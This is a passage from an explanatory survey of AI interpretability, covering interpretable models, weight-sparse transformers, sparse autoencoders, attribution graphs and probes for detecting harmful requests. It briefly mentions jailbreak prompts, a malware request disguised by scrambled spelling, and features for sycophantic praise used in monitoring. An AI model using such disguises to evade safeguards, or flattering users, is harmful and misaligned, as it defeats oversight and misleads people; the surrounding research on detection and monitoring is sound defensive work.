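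The correction would probably also lower the model's score on the test patients, because the asthmatics among them really were less likely to die. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether such a model is safe. In slides for a talk that August, Caruana (2017) described a hypothetical medical model with an AUC of 0.95 and said it was not safe to use, because an expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

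### Monotonic, concept bottleneck and prototype models

In a monotonic model, raising a chosen feature never moves the prediction in the wrong direction. One way to guarantee this in a network of ReLU neurons is to forbid negative weights, so that raising an input can only raise later numbers or leave them unchanged. The counting network needs a negative weight, its output weight of −2, because its output falls from 1 to 0 when the second input comes on.

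A rule that asthma may never lower the predicted risk would have prevented the pneumonia error, but only if someone had thought to add it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and places models with this kind of rule, called monotonic models, near the lightly constrained end. The rest of a monotonic model can still be too complicated to follow.

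A concept bottleneck model first scores the input on concepts that people have named and labelled in the training data. It then predicts the outcome from those scores alone, usually by taking a weighted sum. A bird classifier might score a photograph 0.9 for "red breast" and 0.5 for "webbed feet". If the weights for "robin" are 3 and −2, the total is 2.7 − 1.0 = 1.7. A user who sees that the webbed feet are a shadow can set that score to 0, and the total rises to 2.7.

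The weak point is that a concept's score may encode information its name doesn't cover. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 technical report from the company Guide Labs, gives the example of a score labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The score would still account correctly for the model's output, but its name would mislead readers.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. In Rudin's example, a network that recognises birds learns typical patches for each species during training, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely patches of a new photograph resemble these prototypes and predicts the species with the highest weighted sum of similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from.

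But ordinary network layers still compute the similarity, so a user can see that the network matched two heads but not whether it matched their colour, their shape or the blur behind them. Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps that show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes PRISM, a language model that also uses prototypes, forming each prediction from a mixture of a few, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

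### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In a 2019 journal essay, Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. Rudin starts from the claim that a completely faithful explanation would reproduce everything the black box computes, so people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that can't replace the black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users don't know where.

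An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model gave weight to race, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so the fitted model could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not use it.

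Not every explanation is an imperfect copy of the model, though this part of the case treats them all that way. A counterfactual explanation, for example, is partial but can be exactly true. Rudin replies that a lender cannot know which change would be easiest for the applicant, but that makes the explanation less useful, not false.

Rudin also argues that black boxes are hard to use properly. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Yet Rudin believes that COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so the example is a strong argument against secret and overlong scores but a weak one against neural networks.

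The best-known part of the essay calls it a myth that interpretability must cost accuracy. Rudin means this mainly for data already organised into meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. One piece of evidence comes from CORELS, an algorithm that finds the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

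Rudin also cites a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable additive model performed just as well and won a prize. She also describes a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the results helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

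The pneumonia research supports Rudin only in part. On one of the 1990s datasets, the interpretable model available at the time scored 0.09 lower than the neural networks. Flexible additive models matched black boxes on the other dataset, but they came two decades later. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, because finding the best short list of rules is a hard search problem. CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

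### The argument from many good models

Rudin explains why accurate interpretable models should exist using the Rashomon set, the collection of models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable on a dataset. She argues that when data is limited, many models that make different predictions often fit it well. A large and varied set of such models probably includes some that a simpler function can approximate well, so an accurate interpretable model often exists, even if it is hard to find.

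The counting network and the difference network are a small example. Both get all four on-off cases right, but the difference network's output is much simpler to describe because it is the size of the gap between the two inputs.

The doubtful step in Rudin's argument is the claim that a large set of accurate models probably contains an interpretable one, because a set can be large without containing anything simple. Rudin's evidence that these sets are often large is that very different algorithms tend to perform about equally well on the same data. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect an interpretable model where one kind of model clearly outperforms the others, and Rudin's appendix lists images and speech as fields where the choice of algorithm matters.

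An expert choosing among equally accurate interpretable models can pick the one they would like to be true. Rudin complained in Nautilus that researchers have this freedom with explanations of complex models, but she considers it an advantage here because the expert can apply knowledge that isn't in the data. The expert can at least see how the chosen model makes its decisions, but the model's accuracy and clarity don't show that it has found real-world causes.

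Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be useful even if Rudin is wrong about how accurate interpretable models are, because it would produce evidence for each task.

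### Weight-sparse transformers

A doctor can make sense of a short list of rules about blood pressure because blood pressure means something on its own. A single pixel or sound sample means little by itself, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A good model of images, speech or language therefore has to learn its own features, and people then have to work out what those features are. Models that people can read directly fell far behind neural networks on such data. Prototype and bottleneck models narrow the gap by leaving most of the network unchanged and making only the last steps readable.

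Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a language model's whole computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

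The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the network was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

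The circuit for closing quotations has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Predicting an error they had not yet seen is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a tidy diagram would be.

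Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a model that can compete with the leading ones. They traced only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

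Later work has extended the result without removing these limits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights individually, far more than in dense models. It also cites a critique, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that freezing parts of a model at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the computing demands and the size limit as unsolved.

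A different design, the ParityTransformer, keeps a readable layer throughout the model but replaces its large learned dictionary with a fixed formula that takes no memory. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports training it at the scale of GPT-2 with a modest loss of performance.

### Steerling and its 130,000 concepts

Guide Labs accepted a black box for most of the computation and applied the concept bottleneck at a much larger scale. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. An ordinary transformer produces an activation h, and a concept module splits it into three parts:

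h = k + u + ε

The part k is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The model scores each possible next token y by multiplying h by a list of weights W(y), so the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + ε · W(y)

The score splits exactly into contributions from each concept, so removing one concept at this stage changes the score by that concept's listed contribution. When a user asked about putting all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the reply were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

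Guide Labs used language models to tag millions of documents and group the tags into concepts. To check the concepts' names, it showed people lists of words typical of each concept. People recognised a concept in 55 per cent of responses and saw mostly noise in 17 per cent. In blind ratings covering only 34 concepts, machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) also identifies concepts without labels, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages.

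Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B, 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Those models used at least twice as much computation and were already old by 2026, so the scores do not isolate the concept module's effect on performance. For a fairer comparison, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* trained smaller models with and without the module. It found that the module had a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation, and caused no loss in performance that grew with model size. But the largest of these models used less than a hundredth of Steerling's computation.

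Guide Labs also reports that over 84 per cent of the contribution to token scores came from the concept module. That figure includes the 100,000 unlabelled concepts as well as the named ones, so it does not measure how much of the model's output people can interpret.

The concepts could be edited, but they were hard to control at first. When Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the activations, the concept appeared more strongly in the text than when the prompt simply described it (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the writing quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Further training raised the steered scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

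A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model towards labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no effect on its decisions. The exact split answers part of this objection, since every listed concept affects the score. But it does not guarantee that the names are right, and it does not explain why a concept became active, because the transformer that produces h is still a black box. Guide Labs acknowledges this and claims only that specified kinds of explanation are reliable.

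### Readable parts, too many to read

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and it has 4,456 terms. Its AUC was 0.783, nearly the same as LogitBoost's. Each term is a graph or heat map like those in the pneumonia model, so every part is readable. But even the researchers who built the model did not examine all of it. They showed six terms for each of three patients.

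A doctor can follow the model's prediction for a single patient, because usually fewer than 100 terms matter and sorting them by size puts the important ones first. One patient had a 93 per cent predicted chance of returning to hospital, and the largest terms reflected 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

Searching the model for errors is much harder. At one minute per term, reading it all would take 74 hours, and few people could remember how thousands of terms interact. Sorting the terms by how much they raise risk would not solve this, because an error like the asthma one lowers a patient's predicted risk and would be near the bottom of the list. The patients it endangers would appear to be at low risk and not need checking.

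Rudin allows for large models with short explanations. A lender might use hundreds of rules, such as "at least four bad past trades", each of which is enough to refuse a loan. A rejected applicant needs to see only one rule that applied. But someone confirming that an applicant deserved a loan has to check that none of the rules applied, and an auditor has to read them all.

Defining an interpretable alternative as a model that people can follow is incomplete unless we specify what they need to follow, such as one prediction or the whole model. A doctor can follow the readmission model for one patient, but a regulator who must approve the whole system can barely do so. The same distinction applies to Steerling's concepts and to a sparse transformer with millions of weights, even if each weight has a clear meaning. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be too large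 for people to read without automated help.

### Changing the specimen

These methods replace an existing network rather than help researchers examine it. A hospital that replaces its black box with an additive model learns nothing about the black box. Voosen's microscope comparison therefore fits these methods poorly, at least if the network is the specimen.

The microscope comparison fits better if the model is the instrument and the data are the specimen, as in microscope AI. For example, the pneumonia model showed how hospitals treated asthmatics and how staff recorded heart rates. Caruana and colleagues call such models a window into the data. They also warn that the curves show correlations, so an odd bump might reflect a real cause, an unmeasured factor or chance.

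Weight-sparse transformers have a closer parallel in biology, the model organism, and Gao and colleagues use that term for their networks. Biologists who study development often use a small transparent worm because its cells are easy to see and it shares many mechanisms with other animals. Whether findings from sparse models apply to dense ones depends on universality, the claim that similar circuits form in different models. The errors that both kinds of model made on long lists are some evidence for this claim. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to match a dense one layer by layer, and changing the feature for quotation marks in a sparse model made the dense model switch marks too. But both results involve small models and simple tasks, and a feature that can form only when most weights are zero would not appear in the dense models people use.

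## Networks trained to take a model's activity apart

Networks trained to inspect a model leave the original model in place. Some describe it in sentences, and others produce pictures or lists of components that people must interpret.

### Pictures that excite a neuron

A researcher can study what a neuron in an image network responds to by showing the network thousands of photographs and keeping those that activate the neuron most. The results are often ambiguous. A neuron that responds to a lawn mower on a lawn may be detecting the mower, the grass or both. Feature visualization instead creates an image from scratch. Its usual form is activation maximization, in which a program starts from random pixels, uses backpropagation to find how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats.

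Without further limits, this search tends to find unrecognisable images that excite the neuron strongly, because very few possible images resemble photographs. Researchers at first added hand-written rules that favoured smooth or slightly blurred images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy, Yosinski and colleagues replaced these rules with a second network that generates images, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016).

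The generator G turns a list of numbers, the code y, into an image. Its training rewarded it for rebuilding a photograph from a network's activations, for producing an image that causes similar activations, and for fooling another network whose job was to spot fakes. The search changes the code instead of the pixels, and looks for the y that maximises

Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here Φ is the neuron's activation on the generated image, ‖y‖ is the size of the code, and λ is a small penalty of 0.005. The weights of both networks stay fixed during the search.

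The resulting pictures of candles, lipsticks and table lamps looked almost real. But when Nguyen and colleagues made a series of frames for a network that classifies videos, the frames did not flow smoothly into each other. This led them to shuffle the frames of a real video. The network's classification hardly changed, so it was not using the order of events.

### What the generator adds

A picture's realism might come from the generator rather than the neuron. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered photographs had shuffled quarters for one network, swapped colour channels for another and blur for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurry pictures for the altered classes and mostly normal ones for the rest. The neurons therefore strongly influence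 the pictures' layout, colour and sharpness.

The generator still limits what a researcher can see. It drew human and animal faces badly, so a poor picture of a face is little evidence about the neuron behind it. Picture quality also fell for networks whose design differed from the one used to train the generator, which makes it hard to compare networks. The lawn mower problem also remains in a new form. The generator learned from the same collection of photographs, so it may add grass whenever it draws a mower. The grass may therefore come from the generator, although Nguyen and colleagues suggest it is a sign that the neuron has learned to respond to grass.

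They also chose the search settings by how good the pictures looked, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it excited the neuron, so a clear picture is no better evidence than a murky one. A more basic problem is that each picture describes a single neuron, which helps little if the neuron is polysemantic.

### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. It proposes that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can store three features if the directions point as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees to one another:

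d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, we multiply the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, add the products, and apply ReLU.

| Features present | Activation | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
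| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The false readings of −0.5 are interference caused by the overlap. ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is present. When two are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Both neurons are polysemantic, since each one's activation changes with more than one feature.

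Whether this storage scheme is worthwhile depends on how often features appear together. If each feature independently appears in one input out of 100, two or more appear together in about three inputs out of 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each feature appears half the time.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of made-up features x into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

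x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. When features were often present, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions. As features became rarer, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in other regular shapes. Networks without the ReLU never stored extra features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the result applies to real networks, and researchers still disagree about this.

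A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found this when they tried and failed to build models whose neurons had one meaning each. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), they explain the failure with a network that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each always followed by a different word. Training minimises the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct word. If the neuron responds to one feature, p is 1 when that feature appears and ⅓ otherwise, because the network can't tell the other three apart. The average is then ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network can always narrow the next word to two, so p is always ½ and the average is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they would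 have to take trained models apart instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

The tool they used was the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU( W_e · (x − b_d) + b_e )

x̂ = W_d · f + b_d

The encoder turns x into a long list f, which holds one number for each entry in the dictionary. The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in f and adds up the results to get x̂, a copy of x. W_e is a table of encoder weights, and b_d and b_e are biases. Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the biases to minimise

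loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The training loss has two terms, neither of which requires labels. The first measures how far the network's copy of the model's activity is from the original. The second, the sparsity term, adds a penalty for every feature in use.

We can try this on the activation (−1, 1.73), using the three directions above as both the dictionary and the encoder weights, with all biases at 0 and λ = 0.1. The encoder's sums are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, so f = (0, 2, 0). The decoder outputs 2 × d₂ = (−1, 1.73), which matches the activation, so the loss is just the sparsity penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The autoencoder has identified feature 2, at strength 2, as the only one present.

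The list (1, 3, 1) would also give a perfect copy, since equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Its loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the sparsity term rules it out. Without that term, the loss would not favour the simpler description.

The sparsity term also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Lowering feature 2 from 2 to 1.95 makes the copy slightly worse but reduces the loss to 0.1975, so training favors the lower value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this bias in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by detecting which features are present separately from estimating their strength. Interference causes a different error. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, our encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the copy is only half as large as the original activation.

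### The results of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Many features had a clear theme, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. When they held a feature at a high value, the model generated text that matched its theme.

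They also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copies. This preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5 per cent. They advised caution about such figures, because each further gain takes more features than the last.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) moved from this miniature model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial one. According to a summary, they trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The programmer Willison (2024) highlighted others that represented sycophantic and sarcastic praise, which are closer to what a developer might want to monitor.

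### Replacement models and attribution graphs

An autoencoder lists the features active at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how earlier features produced later ones. Transcoders, the readable imitations of neuron blocks that ProtoMech uses on proteins, are better suited to showing these connections. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes how to use them to trace circuits through those blocks. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to later blocks.

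Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to build a replacement model, in which transcoder features take the place of every neuron block. The best replacement for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Small errors in reproducing the original's activity also build up from layer to layer.

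To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's error on that prompt to each block's output. They also fix the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the resulting local replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

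They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight connecting the two in the local replacement model. If a source has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the target. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Researchers group the remaining features by hand and give each group a name.

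### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In the paper's introductory example, the model answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

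The graph shows a path for the two-step method. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital" because it makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group together activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use the shortcut at the same time.

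The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of these changes.

| Change to the original model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals |
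| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model gave an answer that was not a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate those for California | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas. The switch to Sacramento, California's capital, is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. If the model had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state should not produce the matching capital. Replacing Texas with a place that is not an American state also worked in some cases, but the new features had to be activated more strongly.

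Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence, because the way the researchers apply their changes guarantees that certain effects in earlier layers will match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer, which are not guaranteed to match.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these describe only a small fraction of what the model does. For example, they found that the model chose a rhyme word before it began a line of a poem, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

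The error nodes are one reason for the failures. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the copies had an average error of 21.7 per cent, even with 235 features active per token. An error node influences other nodes, but the graph can't show what it represents or what caused it. This matters most on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused, but they could not trace the source of the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Prompts like this are the ones a safety team would most want to understand.

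The graphs also treat attention as given. In one example, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to that letter, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year, which was the point of tracing the answer.

A third gap is that the graphs normally show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be decisive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to pick out these features from millions of inactive ones and find what suppressed them.

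Even a complete graph could be wrong about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs easier to read by collapsing steps across layers, but this also causes some of the unfaithfulness. In an analogy about capitals and countries, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in layer 1, which hid that features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on LessWrong, reproduced the problem in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder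 rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the sparsity penalty rewarded this. The post also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

A graph for one prompt does not show how the model handles other prompts. Researchers could read the weights between features directly, since these are the same for every input, but superposition adds many spurious connections. In the three-feature example, feature 1 always gives feature 2 a reading of −0.5 only because they share two neurons, but this looks like a circuit in which one suppresses the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole. The team had studied single prompts mainly to avoid them.

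### Results on practical tasks

Dictionaries of features are useful if they let people do something that simpler tools can't. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the task of detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test prompts included kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training set.

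The researchers expected detectors that use a few meaningful features to work better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A detector limited to a few features should be less prone to this.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector based on one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

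Another of their experiments helps explain why. They trained linear probes on the autoencoder's copies of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the information about harmfulness in the original activations. Smith and colleagues add that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single basic concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly and still be the wrong tool for the task.

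This work and similar work elsewhere led the team to give up most of its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested them as the basis for probes on many datasets. These probes occasionally outperformed simpler methods, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

One reply is that these tests favor probes. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it, and will get harder as models improve. In a small example from the DeepMind study, features showed that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers removed the difference. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have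 learned to detect the brackets.

The reply is reasonable, but the objection has more evidence. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the formatting problem without autoencoders, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods found such flaws equally well. Smith and colleagues also argue that a real breakthrough should produce convincing successes more easily than autoencoders have. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* allows that future versions may succeed where current ones have not. For now, a linear probe is the better choice for detecting a known kind of misuse.

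### Splitting features and missing them

The features in a dictionary depend partly on its size. When Bricken and colleagues used 512 features, one of them covered base64. With 4,096 features, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. Of the three in the 4,096-feature dictionary, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded its examples and found ordinary text. They had not known that the model made this distinction.

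They call this feature splitting and regard it as mostly harmless, since in their view a small dictionary gives a summary and a large one fills in the details. But a researcher may need a level of detail that the dictionary doesn't offer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, so that a feature for American cities becomes one for "American cities except New York and Los Angeles". Someone who used that feature to monitor mentions of American cities would miss those two.

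A network that copies activations well can still miss most of the features behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data made from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their copies accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

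The three-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose the dictionary contains the opposites of the true directions, −d₁, −d₂ and −d₃. When only feature 1 is present, the activation is (1, 0), which equals −d₂ − d₃, so the autoencoder can copy it perfectly with two entries. It can do the same when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present, even though the dictionary contains none of the true features. The sparsity term penalizes this dictionary for using two entries where one would do, but training does not always find the sparsest solution.

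Real language models have no list of true features to check against, so nobody can calculate the same percentage for them. But the result shows that a figure such as the 79 per cent from 2023 measures how much of the activation the dictionary reproduces, not how many of the model's features it has found.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Some newer designs address these faults. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, train small dictionaries inside larger ones so that they keep general features as well as specific ones. Smith and colleagues, despite their pessimism, considered this modest change a substantial improvement on the problem of features absorbing parts of others.

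The method has also spread beyond Anthropic. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe open software that draws attribution graphs for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They also describe a separate version from the research group EleutherAI. The company Goodfire published *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Researchers outside Anthropic can now check a claimed circuit on models whose weights they can download.

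Anthropic's researchers use features to investigate troubling transcripts, but a long transcript can produce millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or single words. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average a model's activations over a whole message before decomposing them into features. They tried this on a conversation in which the assistant wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while those from the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

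But averaging loses detail. A language model given only a message's features picked the right message out of ten 74 per cent of the time with averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones. When asked which set of features described a message more completely, though, it chose the averaged set 77 per cent of the time. An investigator might use averaged features to find a suspicious message and then ordinary ones to examine it more closely.

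Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, but that text can be a poor guide to what the feature does. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) examined two features that respond to the word "green" and were both active on a question about the colour of grass. The texts that most activated them looked much the same. Suppressing one feature changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The other feature concerned the codes for green in web design, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about those codes.

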